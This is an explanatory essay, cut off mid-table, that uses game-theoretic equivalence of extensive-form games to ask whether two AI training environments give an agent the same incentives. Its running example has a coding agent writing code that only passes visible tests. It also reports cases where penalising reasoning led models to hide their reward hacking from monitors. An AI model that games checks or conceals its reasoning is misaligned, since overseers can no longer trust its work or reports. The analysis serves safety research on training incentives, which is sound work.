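# Strategic equivalence of extensive-form games as a test of whether two AI training environments give the same incentives

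## Training environments as games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on chance or on what other decision-makers do. Game theorists have exact tests for whether two games that look different pose the same problem to a player who wants the highest expected payoff. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training environment is everything that determines what the system observes, what it can do and what reward it receives. A fully specified training environment can be written as a game, so these tests are useful in machine learning too.

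Developers often change their training environments, for example by splitting one step into two, multiplying every reward by ten or adding a small penalty for long answers, and want to know whether the incentives have changed. A mistake in an environment's incentives can affect a model's behavior on other tasks. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which reinforcement learning aimed at raising capability also taught language models exploitative shortcuts, which carried over to new tasks and became more frequent as the models became more capable.

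### A coding agent in two environments

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and has three options. It can repair the bug honestly, which earns a reward of 1 if the repair passes review (probability 0.6) and 0 otherwise. It can write code that satisfies only the tests visible to the agent, which earns 1 if a hidden check misses the code (probability 0.7) and −1 if the check catches it. Or it can report failure, which earns a certain reward of 0.2.

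The return is the total reward of one episode, meaning one complete run of the task, discounted if the environment gives later rewards less weight. Averaging over chance gives the expected return of each option:

| Option | Calculation | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest repair | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
| Test-only code | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) | 0.4 |
| Report failure | 0.2 | 0.2 |

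In environment A, the agent chooses between honest repair, test-only code and reporting failure in a single step. In environment B, the agent first chooses whether to attempt the bug or report failure. If it attempts the bug, it then chooses between honest repair and test-only code. The bug, the hidden check and the rewards are the same in both.

Each environment can be represented as a game tree, also called an extensive-form game. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) describe the standard components in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*. Play starts at a root. At each point where the game continues, either a player picks a branch or chance selects one according to a fixed probability distribution. Each end point, or leaf, has a payoff for each player. In the bug example, the agent is the only player, and its payoff is the return. The tree for A has one decision point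 with three branches. Two of them lead to chance moves, and the tree ends in five leaves worth 1, 0, 1, −1 and 0.2. The tree for B has the same chance moves and leaves, but two decision points instead of one.

So the trees differ, though it is hard to see how the difference could matter to the agent. They differ partly because a tree records the order of moves even when the order has no effect. According to *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021), the mathematician Harold Kuhn, whose 1953 paper is the classic treatment of the tree form, started with the order of moves and then added what each player knows when moving. The 2021 paper proposes an alternative with no explicit order of play.

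An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. A strategy fixes an action for every information set the player might face. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy, and usually let it assign a probability to each action instead of choosing one. In A the agent has one information set and three deterministic strategies. In B it has two information sets with two actions at each, so it has four deterministic strategies: "attempt, honest", "attempt, test-only", "report, honest" and "report, test-only". The last two always earn 0.2, because an agent that reports failure never reaches the later choice. Merging these two duplicates, which is a step in reducing a tree to a common form, leaves B with the same three returns as A.

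The number of strategies a player has grows exponentially with the number of information sets. *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011) points out that a player with *a* actions at each of *I* information sets has *a* to the power *I* strategies. For example, twenty information sets with two actions each give more than a million strategies.

At each point, a language model has a probability for every continuation, and the software samples one. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy, in which the player randomises separately at each information set. Under a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete plan at the start and then follows it. For example, one mixed strategy in B puts probability 1/2 on "attempt, honest", 1/4 on "attempt, test-only" and 1/4 on the plans that report failure. An agent that attempts with probability 3/4 and then picks honest repair with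 probability 2/3 reaches every leaf with the same probability, so the expected return is 0.45 either way.

Kuhn proved that such a match exists for every mixed strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what it knew or did. Formally, any two histories a player cannot distinguish must contain the same sequence of that player's own past information sets and actions (*Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, 2018). *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) notes that nearly all theoretical and applied work assumes perfect recall.

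AI agents often lack perfect recall, because the software around a language model may cut or summarise a long transcript to make it fit. Suppose an agent picks one of two file formats, the software deletes the transcript, and the agent must then write a reader for the format it picked, with a reward of 1 for a match. A mixed strategy can use the first format throughout in half the episodes and the second throughout in the other half, so it always matches. A behavioural strategy with even odds at both points mismatches half the time, and no other odds reproduce the mixed strategy. The agent can still earn the full reward by always using the first format, so the best achievable return is unchanged. But the set of achievable behaviours is smaller, even though the developer didn't change the rewards or options. Bonanno's open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) also uses a one-player tree to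 show the theorem failing without perfect recall.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given how chance and any other players behave. The best response in both A and B is honest repair.

### Who counts as a player

The example assumed a 0.3 probability of detection. In a real environment, that probability depends on what checks the code, which could be a set of hidden tests, a person, or a second language model acting as judge. If the probability of detection is *d*, test-only code has an expected payoff of (1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*, which is higher than the payoff for honest repair whenever *d* is below 0.2. As long as the developer keeps the judge frozen, *d* is a fixed property of the environment, and the judge can be represented as a chance move in the game tree.

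A judge that learns alongside the agent is a second player with its own payoffs. Suppose the judge can either inspect a submission or let it through, and inspection always exposes test-only code. The judge gets 1 for catching test-only code and loses 0.25 for each inspection. If the agent always repaired honestly, the judge would do best never to inspect, but then the agent would get 1 for test-only code, more than for honest repair. If the agent always wrote test-only code, the judge would always inspect, and the agent would do better to switch to honest repair.

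A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has exactly one. The judge inspects one submission in five, so honest repair and test-only code are each worth 0.6 to the agent. The agent writes test-only code a quarter of the time, so the judge does equally well whether or not it inspects. If a developer had modelled this judge as a chance move with *d* = 0.3, honest repair would have been the only best response. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) states that extensive-form games with perfect recall have at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, but this does not guarantee that two learning systems will find it.

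The number of players in a training environment can differ from the number of models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a blog post on AI safety, distinguishes several things that people conflate when they call two AIs the same: shared weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), context, memory, reward and role in training. Shared reward is the one that matters for a game tree, because a player is defined by its payoff. The post describes a single model that acts as three players, red, blue and green, in one game because the developer updates each colour's moves on that colour's reward alone. It also describes Claude and GPT taking turns while the developer trains them as if they were a single player, so the game tree should treat them as one.

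In a less obvious case, two copies of a model each solve one part of a maths problem in separate contexts, and the developer rewards both for the combined result. The copies are one player in the tree, and that player lacks perfect recall because in each context it doesn't know what it saw in the other. In the three-colour game, a tree with three separate players leaves out an effect of training. Unless the developer blocks it, training on red's reward also adjusts internal computation that blue and green use, so training pushes that computation towards helping all three.

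### Which outputs are moves

Besides its final code, a coding agent writes comments, calls tools, and in most current systems writes out its reasoning first. The game tree can safely leave out this other output only if none of it affects the reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

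The bug example can reproduce the incentive. Suppose the hidden check is weak, with *d* = 0.05, so that test-only code returns 0.9 and is the best response. The agent can write this code openly, mentioning the plan in its reasoning, or silently, without mentioning it. Without a penalty, both versions return 0.9, so the agent is indifferent between them. A penalty of 0.2 on the mention lowers the open version to 0.7 and leaves the silent version at 0.9, which makes silence strictly better. The open version still returns more than honest repair, which returns 0.6, so an agent that could not avoid mentioning its plan would still write test-only code. It would switch to honest repair only if the penalty exceeded 0.3.

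A tree that doesn't include the reasoning as a move leaves all of this out. It has the same three options and task returns as the tree from before the penalty, so a developer who compared the two would conclude that the penalty had not changed the incentives.

Google's numbers, from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), come from a small run that was not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same training, solution features associated with reward hacking (earning reward by a route the developer did not intend) became 26% more common. If those features track the number of hacks, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because it combines two different measures. The best evidence that the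 penalty was responsible is that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer available to the training signal.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a case at Anthropic similar to Google's. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the models' written reasoning) to the reward function. It affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. In a game tree, partial exposure adds a chance move. If a mention lowers the reward by 0.2 whenever the reasoning is exposed, and exposure happens at random in 8% of episodes, a mention lowers the expected reward by 0.016. Even this small difference determines which of two otherwise equal options is best.

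Reward computed only from a model's final output can still affect its reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve text puzzles while penalizing certain content in its final output. In one version, each use of a particular word in the output reduced the reward. Such a penalty can also affect the reasoning because later text depends on earlier text. Reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. A careful game tree therefore includes the reasoning as a move whenever it influences a later move that affects the payoff, which for a reasoning model is nearly always.

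### What the agent can tell apart

Prompts, tool results and error messages determine the agent's information sets. In the original example, the hidden check happens after the agent chooses. Chance could instead move first, assigning 30% of episodes a strict reviewer who catches all test-only code and 70% a lax one who catches none. If the agent cannot see which reviewer it has, its two decision points lie in one information set, and the expected returns are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

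Now suppose the rewards and options stay the same, but the prompt reveals which reviewer the agent faces, perhaps through a file name. The agent then has two information sets and can act differently in each. Test-only code gets a reward of 1 from the lax reviewer, while the best option with the strict reviewer is honest repair, which gets 0.6. The best policy therefore writes test-only code for the lax reviewer, in 70% of episodes, and makes an honest repair for the strict one. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

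Leaks of this kind are easy to miss in a written description of an environment, and some evidence suggests that information sets are the hard part of turning prose into a tree. When Deng and colleagues had language models translate descriptions of games into trees, the models struggled most where players had imperfect information. They did much better with a two-stage method that identifies the information sets first and then builds the full tree. Using this method, the best model solved all 18 games in the researchers' own test set. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the error rates mean little now. Identifying the information sets first still seems right for a person building the tree by hand.

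All points in one information set must offer the same moves, because otherwise the player could tell them apart by the moves available. If one version of an environment gives the agent a web browser and another does not, the agent can tell the versions apart by their lists of tools, so they belong to separate information sets even if the prompts are otherwise identical.

(What a prompt does to a model's behaviour beyond the information it carries is a matter for experiments, which come later.)

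### What belongs in the payoff

The payoff in the tree has to be the quantity that training maximises. This is often not the score on the developer's dashboard.

Length penalties are the simple case. Without one, the reward for honest repair is 0.2 higher than the reward for test-only code. A penalty of 0.0005 per token (a word or piece of a word) removes that advantage when the honest repair is 400 tokens longer.

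Discounting has a similar effect, because slower options lose more of their reward. Suppose honest repair takes 50 steps and test-only code takes 5, and each step multiplies the final reward by 0.99. Honest repair is then worth 0.6 × 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.36, and test-only code 0.4 × 0.99⁵, about 0.38. The best response switches from honest repair to test-only code, even though the discount is only 1% per step. Under the same rule, the extra step before any attempt in environment B multiplies the returns of the two attempt options by a further 0.99. The three options rank the same as in A, but their returns are no longer identical across the two environments.

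A time limit can matter more than either. If the environment cuts episodes off after 40 steps, the 50-step honest repair never finishes and earns whatever reward the developer assigned to unfinished work. Whether the agent sees the remaining time also matters, because it can only condition its actions on what it observes.

Penalties for drifting from the starting model fit less comfortably. Many training set-ups subtract a charge that grows as the model's action probabilities move away from those it started with. The usual charge is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. For a single choice, write π(a) for the trained model's probability of action a, π₀(a) for the starting model's, and R(a) for the expected return. The quantity that training maximises is then

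Σ π(a) · [R(a) + β log π₀(a)] + β · H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. The term β log π₀(a) behaves like an ordinary payoff: a fixed charge on each action, larger for actions that the starting model rarely takes. The entropy term does not, because its size depends on the whole policy and no leaf of a tree can carry it. The best policy now randomises, with probabilities proportional to π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

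This pulls A and B apart. Imagine a starting model that picks evenly among whatever options it has. In A it takes each of the three with probability 1/3. In B it reports failure half the time and takes honest repair and test-only code a quarter of the time each. With β = 0.2, the best policy under the penalty is:

| | Honest repair | Test-only code | Report failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment A | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
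| Environment B | 61.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% |

Splitting the step nearly doubled the rate of reported failure, although every task reward stayed the same. The penalty depends on the starting model's habits, which can depend on how the developer arranges the choice. A developer who uses such a penalty should include the starting model when describing the environment.

### One model in both environments

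So far, each agent has been trained in a single environment. But developers usually train one set of weights on many environments at once. The relevant game is then the mixture, in which a chance move at the root picks the environment and play continues from there.

Suppose environment A has two versions with identical prompts but different checks. Test-only code returns 0.4 under the original check (*d* = 0.3) and 0.9 under the weak check (*d* = 0.05), while honest repair returns 0.6 under both. An agent that could tell the versions apart would repair honestly in the first and write test-only code in the second. Because the prompts are identical, the two decision points fall into one information set. If half of the episodes come from each version, test-only code averages 0.65, so the best policy is to write it everywhere, even in the version where honest repair returns more. Test-only code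 has the higher average return whenever more than 40% of episodes use the weak check.

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that a model cannot behave differently in two kinds of training episode if it cannot distinguish their contexts. So a developer who compares two environments one at a time can get both comparisons right and still be wrong about the incentives of a model trained on both.

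### What "the same incentives" can mean

Suppose the developer raises the reward for reporting failure from 0.2 to 0.5. Honest repair still earns the most, at 0.6, so the optimal policies stay the same, and the change makes no difference to a developer who only cares about optimal behaviour. But reporting failure now earns more than test-only code, whereas before it earned the least. The incentives are therefore different for an agent that cannot manage an honest repair, or one that training leaves short of the optimum.

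Two environments have the same policy ordering when they rank all policies identically by expected return. This is stricter than ranking the individual options identically, because it also covers policies that randomise. For example, raising the reward for reporting failure from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the order of the three options unchanged. But it changes how a policy that splits evenly between honest repair and reporting failure compares with test-only code. Both used to return 0.4, and the mixed policy now returns 0.45.

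Comparing returns cannot show whether training will produce the same behaviour, which is an empirical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of to seek the coin. Both rules earn the same reward on those levels, so comparing returns could not have shown which one the agent would learn.

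The direct way to test whether two environments give the same incentives is to train the same starting model with the same settings in both and compare the results. Explaining any difference is harder. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a given trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

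## Reducing two game trees to a common form

To compare two game trees, game theorists turn each one into a table of payoffs and merge duplicate strategies. The resulting table is that tree's reduced normal form. Two environments have the same reduced form if renaming the strategies in one table gives the other.

### From tree to table

Each of the agent's deterministic strategies, which game theorists call pure strategies, gets a row, and each combination of events outside its control gets a column. Environment B has four rows. It also has four columns, because chance settles whether an honest repair would pass review and whether the hidden check would miss test-only code:

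| Strategy in B | Passes, missed (probability 0.42) | Passes, caught (0.18) | Fails, missed (0.28) | Fails, caught (0.12) | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt, honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Attempt, test-only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Report, honest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Report, test-only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two rows agree in every column, so they merge. Environment A has exactly the three rows that remain, so A and B have the same reduced form.

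For a player who maximises expected payoff, only the averages over chance matter, so the usual table keeps just the final column. Averaging merges more options. For example, if the developer raised the reward for reporting failure to 0.4, the averaged table would merge that option with test-only code, although the two differ in all four chance columns.

A second player that learns can't be averaged out in this way, because its behaviour isn't fixed. Each of its strategies needs its own column, and each cell holds both players' payoffs. Under the rule in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, two strategies can be merged only if they give every player the same payoffs, whatever the opponents do. Suppose an agent gets the same reward whether it puts an honest repair in one file or spreads it over ten, but inspecting the ten-file version reduces a learning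 judge's payoff more. The two strategies stay separate because the difference could change how often the judge inspects, which matters to the agent.

When renaming strategies, it is safest to pair each one with the strategy that does the same thing in the other environment before looking at any payoffs. Suppose a developer swaps the rewards in A, so that test-only code returns 0.6 and honest repair 0.4. The expected returns are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and they match the old list if honest repair in the old environment is paired with test-only code in the new one. By the formal definition, the two environments then have the same reduced form, even though the developer has reversed the incentive they care about.

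### Thompson's four transformations

Developers often know exactly which edit separates two environments and would rather not write out tables. F. B. Thompson's 1952 RAND Corporation memorandum *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* identifies four simple edits to a game tree that preserve its reduced normal form. The chapter *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* in Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) states the exact condition for each edit.

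Coalescing joins two consecutive decisions by the same player into one. In B, it merges "attempt or report" and "honest or test-only" into a single choice among three options, which turns B into A. This is allowed only if the player learns nothing between the two decisions except what it has just chosen. If the agent in B decides to attempt the bug and then sees the file name that reveals whether its reviewer is strict or lax, the reduced table gains two rows. One is the plan that suits each reviewer, test-only code for the lax one and honest repair for the strict one, which returns 0.88 as before. The other is the opposite plan, which returns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.12. With five rows instead of three, this version of B is no longer equivalent to A.

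Interchanging swaps the order of two moves when neither player sees what the other did. For example, if a learning judge decides whether to inspect before it has seen the submission, the software can run either the judge or the agent first, and the payoff table is the same. The table changes if the judge runs first and its decision leaks into a log the agent can read. At the equilibrium inspection rate of one in five, an agent that can't see the decision has an expected payoff of 0.6. An agent that can see it writes test-only code when no inspection is coming and repairs honestly otherwise, which raises its expected payoff to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. In *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) note that players may not regard two such orders as equivalent, since only the first mover can worry about being spied on, so they represent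 truly simultaneous moves directly.

The third edit adds or removes a superfluous move, meaning one that changes nobody's payoff. After the agent reports failure, for example, the environment might have it choose a short or a long wording for the report, with a reward of 0.2 either way. This adds strategies to the list, but all of them merge again. With a length penalty of 0.0005 per token, though, a report that is 100 tokens longer gets 0.15 instead of 0.2, so the choice of wording is no longer superfluous. The extra move can also belong to another player. The judge might have to choose between inspecting and passing before it knows whether there is any code to inspect. If the agent has reported failure and there is no penalty for inspecting, the judge's choice changes nobody's payoff.

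Inflation–deflation merges or splits information sets that differ only in the player's own earlier actions. In the earlier example, an agent picks one of two file formats and then has to write a matching reader. If the software keeps the transcript, the agent has two later information sets, one per format, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. Each strategy includes an instruction for the format it doesn't pick, which has no effect, so the eight strategies reduce to four pairs of format and reader. If the software deletes the transcript, the agent has one later information set and the same four pairs, with the same rewards. This transformation is justified because a player following a pure strategy can infer its earlier action from the strategy, so it doesn't need a record of that action.

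Thompson proved that two finite games have the same reduced normal form exactly when some sequence of these four transformations turns one into the other, up to relabelling. His result does not cover games in which a player can meet the same information set twice in one play of the game. This would happen to an agent if the software wiped its context halfway through an episode and showed it the opening prompt again.

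Each transformation preserves the reduced normal form, so a developer who can describe a change as a chain of transformations knows that this form is unchanged. The theorem also guarantees that a chain exists whenever two trees have the same reduced normal form, but finding it may be awkward. In one worked example in *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, a tree with only five outcomes needs the addition of several superfluous moves, an interchange and an inflation–deflation step before six coalescings bring it to its final form, so the tree grows considerably before it shrinks. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that they know of no elegant proof of the theorem.

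Every one-player game in which no information set repeats is equivalent to a single choice, made at the start, among complete plans. In this sense, a coding task with hundreds of steps is one decision about which policy to follow.

### Chance moves and memory

Thompson's transformations concern the players' moves. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens extended the theorem to games with chance moves by adding two transformations, which are essentially Thompson's coalescing and superfluous-move transformations applied to chance. For example, an environment that sends half of all submissions to a checker that catches test-only code 60% of the time is equivalent to one that checks every submission and catches such code 30% of the time. A random seed that affects neither the rewards nor anything the agent sees is a superfluous chance move, so a developer can delete it from the tree.

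A random detail is harder to dismiss if the agent sees it, because it can change the reduced normal form. Suppose A shows a red or a blue banner with equal probability, and the colour doesn't affect the outcome of any action. The agent can make its choice depend on the colour, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 pure strategies. Honest repair on red and test-only code on blue returns 0.5, while test-only code on red and reported failure on blue returns 0.3. Neither number is in A's table without the banner, so the two reduced normal forms differ, even though the banner only gives the agent another way to randomise.

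Some game theorists handle cases like this with the mixed-strategy reduced normal form, which also deletes any pure strategy whose payoffs equal those of a random mixture of others. For a single agent with chance averaged out, this deletes too much, because only the best and worst options would survive. In the original A, for example, test-only code would be deleted because it returns 0.4, the same as an even mixture of honest repair and reporting failure. It makes more sense to keep the pure-strategy table and check whether each extra row is a mixture of strategies that the other environment also offers.

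Kohlberg and Mertens argued that such transformations leave every strategic feature of a game unchanged and are "irrelevant for correct decision-makings". Liu (2019), in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, disagrees, partly because the order of moves affects how people decide. Interchanging moves can also leave one information set both before and after another. A procedure that solves the game backwards from the end then has no order to follow, so Liu uses a restricted version of interchanging that prevents this.

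Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, object specifically to inflation–deflation. They argue that it changes a game's strategic features because it can turn a game with perfect recall into one without it. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an interpretation that would justify the transformation, in which an information set contains only what the rules of the game reveal and the player supplies its own memory. This is reasonable for a person with a notebook, but much less so for a language model whose transcript the software has deleted.

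How much the deletion matters depends on how the player randomises. According to *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a player who draws a complete plan at the start can play as if it had perfect recall despite certain losses of memory. When a player randomises separately at each step, two different information partitions are never equivalent. Language models sample step by step, so the objection applies to them. In the file-format example, deleting the transcript narrows the agent's range of behaviour but leaves its best return unchanged. A developer who only asks about optimal policies can therefore accept inflation–deflation, but one interested in the whole range of policies should treat the two versions as different environments.

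The original rule for superfluous moves has a similar flaw. It requires the player's later information sets to be the same whichever irrelevant action it took, so a player that moves again must have forgotten its own choice. Elmes and Reny modify the rule to avoid this. They show that the new version, together with coalescing and interchanging, connects any two finite games that have perfect recall and the same reduced normal form, and that every game along the way also has perfect recall. Kasberger (2013), in *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited*, reworks their result in a newer mathematical framework and again finds that three transformations are necessary and sufficient.

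### Comparing trees before attaching payoffs

These results compare games with their payoffs filled in, whereas Battigalli and colleagues compare only the trees and their information sets. They merge a player's strategies if those strategies lead to the same ending whatever the other players do. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if, after relabelling, they have the same endings and each combination of merged strategies leads to the same ending in both.

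This comparison needs only coalescing and interchanging moves, along with the inverses of these transformations. Interchanging here includes making two moves simultaneous when the later player learns nothing about the earlier move. The comparison does not add or remove superfluous moves, because they create extra endings, and two endings can't be treated as one merely because they have the same payoffs.

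The proof also gives a method for reducing a tree. Starting at the root, the method coalesces every pair of decisions that allows it, then pulls up any move that could happen simultaneously with what is already there. It then repeats both steps one level down. The order of these steps can matter, since coalescing two decisions sometimes removes a chance to make two moves simultaneous, but every complete reduction ends in the same minimal tree. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their minimal trees match. Environment B reduces to A in a single step.

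The theorem assumes finite trees, perfect recall and no chance moves. The last assumption rules out nearly every training environment as written. A natural workaround is to treat chance as another player and require its probabilities to match too.

If two trees are behaviourally equivalent and their matching endings give the same rewards, the games also have the same reduced normal form. The converse fails because payoffs can tie by accident. Suppose the developer sets the reward for reporting failure in A to 0.4. Reporting failure then merges with test-only code in the averaged table, which leaves two rows, worth 0.6 and 0.4. An environment that doesn't offer the option of reporting failure has the same two rows, so the payoff test can't distinguish them. If the developer later raises the reward for reporting failure to 0.7, it becomes the best option in A but remains unavailable in the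 other environment. Comparing the trees would have distinguished the environments from the start, because one has five endings and the other has four.

Accidental ties can be harder to spot when a reviewer moves in the middle of the episode. Suppose an agent can report failure or submit a draft. A frozen reviewer either accepts the draft or asks for a revision, and if asked, the agent revises honestly or with test-only code. With some illustrative rewards, the reduced table is:

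| Strategy | Reviewer accepts the draft | Reviewer asks for a revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report failure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Submit, revise honestly | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Submit, revise with test-only code | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In a second environment, the agent must attach to its draft a plan file that commits it to one way of revising, and the reviewer never sees the file. The reviewer's acceptance of the draft, which was a single ending in the first environment, is now two endings, one with an honest plan and one with a test-only plan. The two environments still have identical tables, because both of these endings give a reward of 0.7. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for honest plan files, the second row becomes 0.8 and 0.7. No reward rule in the first environment can reproduce this, because an accepted draft there is the same ending whatever the agent would have done if asked to revise.

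This pair of trees follows an example by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, who also use it to show that some reduced tables aren't the full, unmerged table of any tree. The first environment's reduced table is one of these if its cells hold endings instead of payoffs. The reviewer has two strategies and the agent has three, so a matching tree would have to give the reviewer a single decision with two options and the agent a single decision with three. If the agent moves first, a tree with four endings has to give it two options that end the episode immediately, but the table has only one such option. If the reviewer moves first, one of its options has to end the episode immediately, but neither column of the table has the same ending in every row. So a developer can't recover the original tree from the reduced table without a record of the merges, and should keep the tree.

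The table also leaves out some structure that game theorists often care about. Games with the same reduced normal form can have different information sets and subgames (parts of a tree that form games of their own), as Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson observe in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*. These differences matter most for equilibrium concepts that depend on the tree. The paper identifies a property of information sets and subgames, strategic independence, that survives the reduction.

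If the rewards are final, the payoff table is enough to compare what the environments reward. A developer who expects to retune the rewards should compare the trees instead, because a match that depends on a tie can disappear with the next adjustment.

### What the comparison costs

An agent with ten information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies. If a second player also has 1,024, the payoff table has 1,048,576 cells.

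The number of strategies left after merging depends on how the decisions are arranged in the tree. Suppose the agent faces up to ten decisions in a row, each offering "stop" or "continue", and stopping ends the episode. Only the first stop matters, so the 1,024 strategies merge into 11. Now suppose chance picks one of ten prompts, each with two possible answers. The agent might face any of them, so a strategy's answer to every prompt matters, and unless payoffs tie, none of the 1,024 strategies merge.

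Listing every strategy before merging can be infeasible even when the final table is small. An agent that makes ten binary choices in a row and remembers all of them has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 information sets, and therefore 2¹⁰²³ pure strategies, a number with 308 digits. Nearly all of the instructions in each strategy concern situations that the agent's own earlier choices rule out, so merging leaves only 1,024 plans, one for each path through the tree. Coalescing the tree directly produces the same 1,024 plans without listing every strategy.

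Software for solving games usually uses the sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel introduced in 1996, instead of the strategy list. The sequence form describes a policy by one weight for each sequence of the player's own actions. The weight is the probability that the policy plays that sequence when chance and the other players allow it. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weight of the sequence that led there must equal the sum of the weights of the sequences that extend it by one action at that set. The sequence form requires perfect recall, because each information set must have a single sequence of the player's own actions leading to it.

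In environment B, *x* is the weight on "attempt", *h* on "attempt, honest", *t* on "attempt, test-only" and *r* on "report". The constraints are *x* + *r* = 1 and *h* + *t* = *x*, and the expected return is 0.6*h* + 0.4*t* + 0.2*r*. An agent that attempts with probability 3/4 and then repairs honestly with probability 2/3 has *h* = 0.5, *t* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.25. Coalescing corresponds to substituting *h* + *t* for *x* in the first constraint, which gives *h* + *t* + *r* = 1, the constraint in environment A. The formula for the return is also the same in both environments.

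The difference in size grows with the number of information sets. The ten-prompt environment needs 21 weights instead of 1,024 rows. A developer can compare two versions of it that have the same prompts and answers by checking the coefficients in their return formulas. If the coefficients match, every policy has the same expected return in both versions.

Building the tree can still be the bottleneck for language models. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) studies an adversarial version of Twenty Questions, in which one player picks an item and the other has to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A language model proposes the questions and supplies the answers. Two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, such as this one, can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But every information set required calls to the language model, and the complete tree for 25 items,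 with 3,763 information sets, took five to six hours to build. If each information set had two options, the number of strategies to list would have over 1,100 digits, while the sequence form would need 7,527 weights. For around 100 items, building the complete tree was infeasible, so Cui and colleagues built only the part just ahead of the current question.

Once both tables are finished, the developer still has to match them. A developer who already knows which strategy corresponds to which needs only one pass over the cells. Otherwise, they have to find a correspondence. For a single agent with chance averaged out, they only need to sort the two lists of returns, although the resulting match could pair honest repair in one environment with test-only code in the other. With two players and ten strategies each, there are 10! × 10! ways to relabel the table, about 13 trillion.

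There are better methods than trying every relabelling, but the general problem is as hard as graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes). *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves this even for two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed or exactly shared. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) shows that fully reducing the tables first doesn't make the problem easier in general, and neither does requiring the payoffs to match exactly instead of up to a change of scale.

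Training environments usually compute payoffs with a program instead of listing them in a table. Gabarró Vallès, García and Serna Iglesias (2010) show in *The Complexity of game isomorphism* that the difficulty of deciding whether two games match depends on how compactly the games are described. If the payoffs are listed in tables, the problem is equivalent to graph isomorphism. If a program computes them, it is equivalent to deciding whether the inputs of one logic circuit can be reordered so that it computes the same function as another. Both results hold whether the match must preserve the payoffs themselves or only each player's ranking of the outcomes. Gabarró, García and Serna (2013) find in *On the hardness of game equivalence under local isomorphism* that the problem is just as hard for a looser match, which preserves a player's ranking only between outcomes that differ in that player's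 own action.

A developer who made one environment by editing the other normally knows the correspondence between them and doesn't have to search for it. Checking that correspondence can still be hard when a program computes the rewards. One differing cell is enough to prove a mismatch, but ruling one out may require checking exponentially many cells.

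## Which payoff differences leave incentives unchanged

After a developer has paired the strategies of two environments, the payoffs rarely match exactly. One environment may score answers from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100, or only one may give a bonus for finishing. Whether this matters depends on how much the developer wants to preserve. The table lists the usual standards of equivalence from strictest to loosest. A belief is a set of probabilities, one for each thing the other players might do.

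| Standard | What the two games share |
| --- | --- |
| Identical payoffs | Every number |
| Strategic equivalence | Each player's payoffs, up to a positive multiple and a term the player can't influence |
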